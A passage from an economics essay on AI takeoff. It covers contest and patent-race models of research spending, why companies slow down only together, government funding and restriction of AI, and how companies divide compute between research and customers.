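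A share price can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Interest rates depend on how much richer lenders expect to become, whichever company earns the profits. High share prices alongside low interest rates would therefore make sense if investors expect large profits for a few companies without a dramatic rise in general prosperity. They would also make sense if investors haven't thought carefully about takeoff at all. It would be unwise to read such prices too precisely, since prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

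### Spending to win a prize

Rivalry changes the calculation because a company's research can decide who earns the profits as well as how large they are. Economists often describe this with a contest for a prize worth V, in which each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a company spends x and its rivals together spend Y, then:

expected profit = V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

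One more dollar raises the company's chance of winning by Y ÷ (x + Y)². It keeps spending until that dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize:

V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1

With n equal companies, the rivals spend Y = (n − 1)x and everyone together spends nx. Substituting these gives the spending of each company:

x = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

Total spending is n times this, or (n − 1)V ÷ n. The table shows the result for a prize of $1 trillion.

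| Companies | Spending by each ($ billion) | Total spending ($ billion) | Expected profit of each ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

As more companies compete, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Five companies competing for $1 trillion, for example, would spend $800 billion between them. If the research only determined which company won, a planner would consider almost all of this spending wasteful.

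The contest exaggerates the waste, because AI research also produces better AI. But part of what a successful company gains comes from its rivals. Imagine that customers pay one company $30 billion a year for its model, and another company releases a model worth $3 billion a year more to them. If the older company doesn't respond, the newcomer can charge almost $33 billion, although society is only $3 billion better off. Economists call the other $30 billion business stealing. If the older company cuts its price to its running costs, the newcomer can charge only $3 billion above that price. The price cuts that reduce the capture share therefore also reduce the reward for taking a rival's customers.

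AI customers switch providers quickly. OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic combined rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s, according to Wall Street Journal data that Freedom Bunker reproduces. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, so they probably overstate how fast the whole market moves. Still, they suggest that a company can gain or lose a lot of revenue through a single release.

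### Races to be first

In patent-race models, each company's research determines how soon it is likely to make a discovery, and the first to succeed takes the profit. Suppose a company is on course to make a discovery in 24 months, and a rival will make it in 23. By spending another $10 billion, the company can finish in 22 months and win a patent worth $100 billion. Society gets the discovery one month earlier, and if the benefits are $60 billion a year, that month is worth $5 billion, half of what the company spent.

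In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Glenn Loury (1979) assumed that companies pay for their research upfront. In his model, each company spends less as the number of rivals rises, but the discovery tends to arrive sooner because more companies are looking for it. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) assumed instead that companies pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. Under that assumption, each company spends more when it faces more rivals. AI research has features of both models, since a company commits to computing contracts years ahead but can hire researchers or move chips between projects much sooner.

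How much rivals spend also depends on how close they are. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race with many steps. In their model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. A company that falls far behind may almost give up. This would make rivalry strongest in a field like AI, where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them gained a large lead, total spending could fall even though progress had just sped up.

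*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of an AI race, and it examines safety precautions rather than research spending. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but a disaster can occur if the winner takes too few. Adding more teams can raise the risk of disaster. Better information about rivals' progress can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. Teams can't invest to improve their skill, so the model gives no estimate of how rivalry changes research spending or the length of takeoff.

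### Why a company might slow down only if others do

The contest also shows why companies may want a slower race but be unwilling to slow down alone. With two rivals and a prize of $1 trillion, each spends $250 billion and expects a profit of $250 billion. The table shows what a company can expect if it or its rival halves its spending.

| Company's own spending | Its profit if the rival spends $250 billion | Its profit if the rival spends $125 billion |
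|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $250 billion | $417 billion |
| $125 billion | $208 billion | $375 billion |

Both companies gain $125 billion if they halve their spending together, because their chances of winning stay the same. A company that halves its spending alone loses $42 billion, and if it expects its rival to cut, it does better by keeping its own spending up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The figures exclude any benefit from safer AI, which would make cutting together even more attractive.

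AI companies' statements in 2026 largely fit this pattern. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also repeats a critic's complaint that the company had dropped its earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own, along with its remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

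Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and announces that Anthropic will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

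Anthropic on its own will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. But it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that companies comply, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

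Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month before the listing. Companies have an interest in appearing responsible, and a law that slows everyone would protect whichever company is ahead. But Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, companies will sometimes give up a competitive advantage for safety, which the simple contest does not account for.

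Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day. Investors may still have thought that a general slowdown would save every company money, as in the table.

### Weighing spillovers against rivalry

The investor's formula for returns can combine both forces. If total research spending R produces a benefit of B × R^ε for society, a planner chooses R to make this benefit minus the cost as large as possible. Now let companies capture a fraction κ of the benefit and divide it in proportion to what each spends. With n equal companies:

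companies' total spending ÷ planner's spending = [κ × (1 − (1 − ε)/n) ÷ ε]^(1/(1 − ε))

The table gives the result when ε is one half.

| Share of the benefit that companies capture together | One company | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% of the planner's spending | 225% | 324% |
| 75% | 56% | 127% | 182% |
| 50% | 25% | 56% | 81% |
| 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

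Moving from one company to five always raises spending by a factor of 3.24 in this model, but spending still falls short of the planner's level unless the five capture more than 56% of the benefit. At Nordhaus's capture share, rivalry barely changes the shortfall. The results of Bloom and his colleagues already include business stealing, so they need no separate adjustment for rivalry. If AI companies, like the firms in that study, received 38% of society's return on their last dollar of research, they would spend about 15% of what a planner would.

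More competitors can even lower total spending, because they also push down prices. If one company would capture half the benefit and five would together capture only a quarter, going from one company to five reduces total spending from 25% to 20% of the planner's level.

Rivalry is more likely to make companies spend too much when research has steeply diminishing returns, because extra spending then does more to decide who profits than to create anything new. If ε is 0.1, five companies spend too much once they capture more than about 12% of the benefit.

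On balance, the evidence suggests that spillovers reduce spending more than rivalry raises it. Studies of other industries find that companies capture only a small share of the value their research creates, and AI advances are copied quickly. AI companies therefore probably spend less than a planner who counts only the economic benefits would, but more than a single company without rivals would if it captured the same share. This doesn't show that they spend too little, because such a planner ignores the dangers of AI.

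The balance would shift if the leading company could turn a small advantage into a lasting one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If that is right, the winner might keep its profits for many years, which would raise both the capture share and the reward for being first. So far, no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead for long.

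## Why governments fund or restrain AI research

A government is held responsible for the spillovers and dangers of AI research that companies largely ignore. It can count lower prices for customers, useful discoveries by rival companies and a stronger army as returns on the research, but it also has to deal with accidents, unemployed workers and angry voters.

### A government's objective

One way to write down these considerations, with every term measured in dollars, is:

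net value = company profits + spillovers + m × tax revenue + military advantage − accidents − unemployment − public opposition − (1 + m) × public money

The government can't count all its tax revenue as a gain, because whoever pays the tax loses the same amount. But extra revenue lets it reduce other taxes that discourage work and investment, and m measures this benefit per dollar. If m is 0.3, a dollar of public money costs the country $1.30, and a dollar of new revenue brings a gain of 30 cents.

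| Term | Effect on public support for AI research | How a company treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | raises it | counts its own |
| Spillovers | raises it | ignores them |
| Tax revenue | raises it | counts its own taxes as a cost |
| Military advantage | raises it | counts only what armed forces pay |
| Accidents | lowers it | counts only its own losses |
| Unemployment | lowers it | mostly ignores it |
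| Public opposition | lowers it | counts lost sales and delayed projects |
| Public money | lowers it | counts subsidies as income |

Suppose that a $100 billion research programme would earn companies $60 billion and benefit other people by $90 billion. No company would pay for it alone. If the programme also raises $40 billion in taxes and m is 0.3, the government gains $32 billion after costs, or $52 billion if it values the military advantage at $20 billion. A 5% chance of an accident costing $1 trillion, plus $10 billion of harm from unemployment and public opposition, would reduce that $52 billion to minus $8 billion. If the chance of an accident were 2.5%, the net value would be $17 billion. Because nobody can measure this chance well, two governments with the same goals could estimate it differently and choose opposite policies.

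Governments can usually wait longer for a return than companies can. A government that borrows at 2% after inflation could value a payoff of $100 billion in ten years at $82 billion today, more than twice what an investor with a 10% discount rate would. It should use a higher rate if the payoff is risky.

Tax revenue may fall short of expectations even if AI makes the economy much larger. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than 80% of American federal revenue, and the corporate income tax only about a tenth. If AI moved $1 trillion of income from wages taxed at 25% to profits taxed at 15%, the government would lose $100 billion a year while more people needed unemployment benefits.

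Military advantage, like the prize in a contest between companies, depends on what rivals do. If two governments each spend another $100 billion, they may end up no safer relative to each other, although both still gain any civilian benefits.

### What an earlier takeoff could be worth

Sytsma (2025) estimates some of the benefits in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. His model for RAND, a policy research institute, compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents can replace workers and copy themselves. Across 1,000 simulations running to 2045, annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in the economy with agents.

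Sytsma then moves the date when agents can first copy themselves one year earlier. At a discount rate of 8%, the median gain is about 60% of a year's national output, though the middle 90% of his simulations range from 20% to 380%. Dividing the median by twelve gives about 5% of a year's output for each month, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of American output, so even a government that cared only about its budget might pay up to $240 billion to gain one month. These figures measure the value of an earlier start, which would not necessarily make takeoff shorter.

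The model assumes that the agents are safe. It also leaves out rival countries and the costs of unemployment, so it covers only the economic benefits in the government's objective. Sytsma calculates separately that, to justify giving up agents, the other benefits of avoiding them would have to equal 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's national output, depending on the government's attitude to risk. He considers the lower figure modest compared with the possible cost of a catastrophe.

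Based on the monthly figure, a six-month delay would cost about 30% of a year's output. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of ten years' output, the delay would break even by reducing the chance of one by three percentage points. A government that accepted these numbers could reasonably spend heavily on AI and still slow it down for safety.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, and NASA received about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo Moon programme. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that those shares would now amount to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made a similar programme for advanced AI its top recommendation.

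They estimate that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's run and 500 times as many as the largest run known when they wrote. They assume that the government starts the project, that companies' computing power comes under one organisation, and that money and political support are plentiful.

Berg and Ho reach this figure in two ways. In the first, they assume that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware. They also assume that computing per dollar improves by 30% a year and that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed during a 100-day run. This gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations. In the second, they extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and assume that the project controls nearly all the AI chips in the United States. It would have the equivalent of 27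 million H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used for AI, and could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

These chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply it. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put the project's orders first.

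The $244 billion is close to what American companies would spend on AI hardware anyway if the trend continued, so much of the gain would come from combining chips that companies would otherwise use separately. Berg and Ho estimate that combining the chips would alone give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring growth in training runs forward by about a year.

The estimate does not account for several difficulties. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and that war could cut off the chip supply. Heavy buying would raise chip prices. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, however much money they have.

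Private spending has already passed the historical benchmarks. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, which equals about 1.2% of US output, one and a half times NASA's share at its peak. Not all of this was for AI, and some was spent abroad. Even so, a government would now contribute more by pooling chips, securing electricity and overriding local objections than by providing money.

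### What governments spend now

The Genesis Mission is the American programme most often compared with the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and the Department of Energy leads it. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be about a 24th of the cost of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Much of the money pays for using AI in other sciences rather than for research to develop AI itself.

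Companies have promised another $2.5 billion for the Genesis Mission, partly as computing power and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But the mission's director says a lack of funding limits its scale. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. The United States could borrow far more than that, so the limit on funding is political.

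The money also competes with other research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) points to cuts in research on chronic disease and climate change. If those cuts pay for AI projects, the government is reallocating existing public research money.

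The American government supports AI in other ways too. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and another $11 billion for chip research.

China relies more on state investment funds. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In January 2025 it added an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, partly with money from the chip fund. Private plans are similar in size. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

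In the same month, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to attract €200 billion of investment, most of it private. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI.

| Spending | Period | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US defence contracts with four AI companies | from 2025 | up to 0.8 |
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | announced by July 2026 | over 5 |
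| EU fund for AI gigafactories | announced 2025, several years | about 21 |
| US subsidies for chip factories | from 2022, several years | 39 |
| China's third chip fund | from 2024, several years | about 47 |
| Capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms | 2025 alone | 380 |

The public figures cover different periods and purposes, and they omit secret military work, local subsidies and tax breaks. Even so, public programmes are small next to private investment. Company budgets are more useful than government budgets for forecasting total AI spending over the next year or two.

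### What governments restrict

Governments may affect takeoff more through rules than through spending. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China. These controls aim to preserve a military advantage, but they reduce American companies' sales and the government's tax revenue. Trump made the opposite trade-off in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Controls may tighten again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe support in both parties for adding stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

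Public opposition in the United States has focused on data centres. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some bills before Congress would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure.

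Federal safety policy is still mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In October, a federal task force began a 120-day review and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

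Several states have gone further. California requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) also describes a proposal in Congress that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and would let inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

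The technology trade group CCIA wants federal law to override state AI rules, and its argument relies on tax revenue. Its chief economist estimates that faster AI adoption would raise federal revenue by $561 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The figure also leaves out any accidents that the state rules might prevent.

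Since August 2023, China has required public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment. The European Union has applied rules to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The rules require developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models. The law presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Dutch government has barred very large data centres from most of the country since 2022.

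Some of these rules burden companies far more than others. An audit might take a small part of a developer's budget, while a refused building permit could delay a data centre by years. A takeoff model should therefore represent safety rules and limits on data centres separately.

### Whether public money adds to private research

If a government gives a company $1 billion for research, the company might do $1 billion more research, or it might cut its own spending and do no more than before. Economists call the second result crowding out. Public money can also crowd in private research, for example by paying for a laboratory that makes further projects cheaper.

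It is hard to tell how government funding affects private research, because governments often fund industries that are already growing. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) address this problem in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* by studying defence research. Defence budgets change largely because of wars and politics, not because of an industry's commercial prospects. The economists predict how much each industry would receive from these changes, based on its usual share, and measure how private research responds. They use data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France.

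Moretti and colleagues find that government-funded research crowds in private research. When government-funded research rises by 10%, privately funded research in the same industry or firm rises by 5% to 6%, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. The additional private research raises productivity. Private research in the same industry also rises in other countries, which is good for the world but reduces any military advantage for the funding country.

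The think tank ITIF (2019) used an earlier estimate of 4.3% to turn the result into dollars. It calculated that $70 billion of American defence research in 2004 led to about $71 billion of additional private research. The conversion is:

extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × private research ÷ public research

This formula gives absurd results for AI. With $5 billion of public money, $380 billion of private investment and an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that each extra public dollar would attract $38 from companies. The study covers industries where governments paid for a much larger share of research, so its elasticity shouldn't be applied to AI in this way.

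Other studies are less encouraging. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Scott Wallsten (2000) found that grants to small American companies replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared companies that ranked just above and just below the cut-off for Department of Energy grants. Early grants roughly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital, but larger follow-up grants had no such effect. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) showed that part of government research funding goes into higher pay for researchers, because their number cannot rise quickly.

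Public money is most likely to add to AI research when it pays for projects that companies avoid, such as basic research and safety work with no immediate customers. A grant to a leading AI company probably adds less, because investors are already willing to fund the company and it competes for the same researchers and chips as everyone else.

### Sudden entry and sudden restriction

The Full Takeoff Model includes governments among the actors who realize AI's potential, but assumes that everyone's investment then grows at a steady rate. Government programmes seldom grow so steadily. NASA's yearly spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, then began falling before the 1969 Moon landing and was down to $3.8 billion by 1970.

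Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts similarly abrupt action on AI in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. In his scenario, American officials become frightened around 2026 or 2027, and the national security state gets heavily involved. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts that AI may become essential to military competition, but argues that this need not lead to a government takeover. The voluntary accord of 2026 fits this view better than Aschenbrenner's so far, though the period he describes isn't over.

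In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considers a scenario in which one large buyer could suddenly make the largest training run 100 times bigger by reserving most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year. If the gap between partly and fully capable AI were only a factor of 100, that purchase could close it almost at once.

A takeoff model could include such events by giving the government a changing probability of acting each year:

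chance of a crash programme = a + b × rival's lead

chance of a restriction = c + d × harm from recent accidents

The rival's lead is measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. If a is 2% and b is 20%, a rival half an order of magnitude ahead raises the yearly chance of a crash programme to 12%. The modeller also has to choose how much each policy changes growth and how long the policy lasts. A second government could follow the same rules, in which case one country's crash programme would make the other's more likely.

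Suppose takeoff requires effective compute to grow by four orders of magnitude, and it normally grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. After two years, a crash programme might double this rate, or an accident might lead to a restriction that cuts it to 0.1 for three years.

| Government action | Takeoff length (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Crash programme after two years | 5 |
| Three-year restriction after two years | 10.4 |

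If the crash programme and the restriction are equally likely, the average takeoff length is 7.7 years. A smooth growth rate could reproduce that average, but takeoff would not last 7.7 years in either case in this example. Someone who planned for 7.7 years would be almost three years late under the crash programme and almost three years early under the restriction.

Too few comparable events have occurred to estimate these probabilities well, and even famous cases are ambiguous. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for decades after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but rising costs had already reduced orders sharply. An AI accident could also lead to a crash programme instead of a restriction, if officials decide that only the state can develop AI safely.

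Companies would respond before the government acted. They would build fewer data centres if they expected the government to seize them without full payment, but they might hurry to finish them if they expected a ban on new ones in two years. GATE's optional setting for uncertainty is a starting point for modelling this, but it would need to be extended to include possible accidents, hostile laws and rival programmes.

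## How AI companies divide computing power between research and customers

An AI company that has raised money and bought chips still has to decide what to run on them. It can test new ideas in experiments, train its next model or serve customers with the current one. Suppose that a company doubles its stock from 100,000 chips to 200,000, and that demand grows so fast that it raises the number serving customers from 40,000 to 140,000. Research still gets 60,000 chips. Investment has doubled, but research computing hasn't grown at all. A takeoff model therefore needs two decisions, how many chips to buy and how to divide them:

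growth of research computing = growth of total computing + growth of research's share

### What the last chip is worth

Serving customers earns money now, which can pay for more chips. Research earns nothing at first, but a better model raises what the company can earn from every chip it runs later, including chips it hasn't bought yet. Under the equal-returns condition, the last chip is worth the same in both uses:

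(1 + μ) × profit from one more chip serving customers = later profit from one more chip on research ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here r is the discount rate and T is the number of years before the research pays off. The premium μ (mu) is the extra value a company places on a dollar today because it can't easily borrow or sell shares. It is zero for a company with plenty of cash. The price of the chip doesn't appear, because the company has already paid it.

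Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips and plenty of cash. If S thousand of them serve customers, they earn $200 million × √S this year. If the other R thousand do research, they raise the profit from each chip in two years' time by $1,000 × √R. The company expects to have 300,000 chips by then, so the research is worth $300 million × √R. At a discount rate of 10%, the last chip is worth the same in both uses when:

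R/S = (300 ÷ (200 × 1.1²))² = 1.54

The company assigns about 61,000 chips to research and 39,000 to serving customers. At that split, the last chip assigned to either use is worth about $15,900. If the company assigned 80,000 chips to research, the last one would be worth only $13,900 there but could earn $22,400 serving customers.

| Change to the example | Chips on research | Chips serving customers |
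|---|---|---|
| None | 61,000 | 39,000 |
| Discount rate of 20% | 52,000 | 48,000 |
| Cash shortage that makes $1 today worth $1.50 | 41,000 | 59,000 |
| Rival copies the research and halves its payoff | 28,000 | 72,000 |
| Research also stops customers leaving for a rival, which raises its payoff by half | 78,000 | 22,000 |
| 600,000 chips in two years instead of 300,000 | 86,000 | 14,000 |

The exact numbers depend on the square roots, which assume a particular rate of diminishing returns, but the directions of the effects hold more generally. A company that expects to grow has more reason to do research now, because it will use the results on more chips. If investors suddenly doubt that growth, the company may move chips from research to serving customers even before it cuts its chip purchases.

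A close rival can lead a company to devote either more or less of its computing power to research. One reason to do less is that the rival can copy the results, which takes much less computing power when most of the original research went into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A competitor that already knew which methods worked could therefore have reached a similar result with a fraction of the computing power. But a company that falls behind may lose its customers, which is a reason to do more research.

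Competition also affects how a company divides its research computing. OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. According to Epoch AI, a larger run would have taken more time, and OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure. But its total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked only the largest training run could have wrongly inferred a slowdown.

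A company that is short of cash has more reason to use its computing power to serve customers, because their payments can finance later research. If a chip serving customers earns enough this year to rent three chips next year, the company can triple its research by waiting a year. This works only if the extra chips are available. When suppliers have none left, more revenue buys little extra computing power, and the company has less reason to postpone research.

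### What companies disclose

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most detailed official figures, though it doesn't report research computing separately. Tom's Hardware estimated the missing amounts from the totals.

| Anthropic's computing ($ billion) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | disclosed |
| Paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | disclosed |
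| Free access to Claude | at most 0.12 | at most 0.64 | estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 1.20 | at least 5.93 | estimated |

By these figures, the share for training, research and internal use rose from about 51% to 66%, and computing for these uses grew almost fivefold. Most of that growth came from buying more computing, since the total grew about 3.8-fold, but the larger share made the result almost 30% higher than it would have been at 51%. Dollars are an imperfect measure of chips, since Anthropic's suppliers charge different prices and it pays more for capacity rented at short notice.

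Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it could supply throughout this period, so using computing for research meant giving up a lot of sales. It earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of computing that served paying customers, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If it could have sold more at the same prices, each dollar of computing used for research had to produce research worth about $5.50 to justify the lost sales.

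That figure is probably too high for the last dollar spent. Customers use AI more at some hours than at others, so a company can run experiments on chips that would otherwise be idle. Anthropic can also rent extra capacity, and where it is available, the last chip can't be worth much more than its rent. Anthropic may also have needed some of its research just to keep existing customers. But it still had most of the money it had raised, so it had little need to sacrifice research for immediate revenue.

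The best public figures for OpenAI are outside estimates. Epoch AI combined press reports of the company's total computing costs in 2024 with its own estimates of the cost of training the models released between April 2024 and March 2025. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

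OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, and the $9 billion projected for research that year would be a little over half of it. The two numbers come from separate estimates, one of them a forecast, so the true research share could easily have been 45% or 65%.

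There is less evidence about other developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that final training runs also took a small part of research computing at several Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a research institute's model family. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, now rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. That makes sense if a competitor will pay more to rent a chip than SpaceX expects to gain by using it.

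### How takeoff models divide computing

The Full Takeoff Model sets the division by assumption. According to a footnote in Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, the share of the world's computing used to run AI systems that do software research rises quickly after wake-up, to a cap of about 20%. Nobody in the model loses revenue when this share rises, so the incentive to serve customers can't limit it.

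The cap applies to the world's computing, and a single company could use a very different share of its own computing to run AI researchers. Epoch AI believes that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. If frontier companies held 40% of the world's AI computing and did all the software research, they would have to use half of their own computing to run AI researchers before the worldwide share reached 20%. The other half would have to cover experiments, training and all their customers.

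Davidson had less reason to worry about this conflict because he calculated that by the time anyone trained AI able to do all cognitive tasks, the world could run roughly ten trillion copies of it. A fifth of those would be two trillion AI researchers, compared with the tens of thousands of people who worked on the most advanced AI software when he wrote. With so many copies, it hardly matters whether research gets 10% or 20% of them. But if fully capable AI takes much less computing power to train than he assumed, it could arrive while chips are still scarce, and then the split would matter a lot.

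The planner in *GATE* weighs training AI against running it. But the model treats software research as an amount of money spent, so it leaves out how a company's experiments compete with training and customers for the same chips.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a more detailed breakdown, using percentages its forecasters chose themselves. They expect a leading company that is automating its research to use about 35% of its computing power for experiments and 20% for generating synthetic training data. Final training runs and outside customers get about 20% each, and only 5% to 10% goes to running the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish computing for experiments, training and running AI researchers. In the version of their model where AI revenue funds more chips, investment in all three grows in proportion to output, so a company can't shift investment toward a use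 whose returns rise.

A company that already devotes most of its computing power to research gains little by shifting the rest away from customers. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in early 2026, it could have raised its computing power for training, research and internal use by about half. That is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude, or about four months of progress at the average rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in Davidson's simple calculation. The company could lose more than that if customer demand reduced the research share. A drop from 66% to 6.6% would be a loss of one order of magnitude, or two years of progress at the same rate.

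### Selling AI labour or using it for research

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, add another choice. A company can sell an agent's work to customers or assign the agent to its own research. The cost of using it for research is the revenue that the company gives up, which may be much more than the cost of running the chips. The company gains from keeping the agent when:

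value of its work to research > what customers would pay for the same computing

At Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026, $10 of computing would bring in about $55 from customers after fees and marketing. If an AI agent uses that computing to do research worth $30, the research covers the agent's running cost, but the company would earn more by selling the agent's time to customers. If the company can rent the same amount of extra computing for $15, it can both do the research and serve the customers.

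Surveys of how much AI helps technical staff give a rough idea of its value to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, the lower figure implies extra work worth $400,000. A company could give up that much revenue a year to supply the researcher with AI, which is equivalent to about $73,000 of computing at Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of computing. However, people judge their own productivity poorly, and the first few hours of an agent's help are probably worth more than the last.

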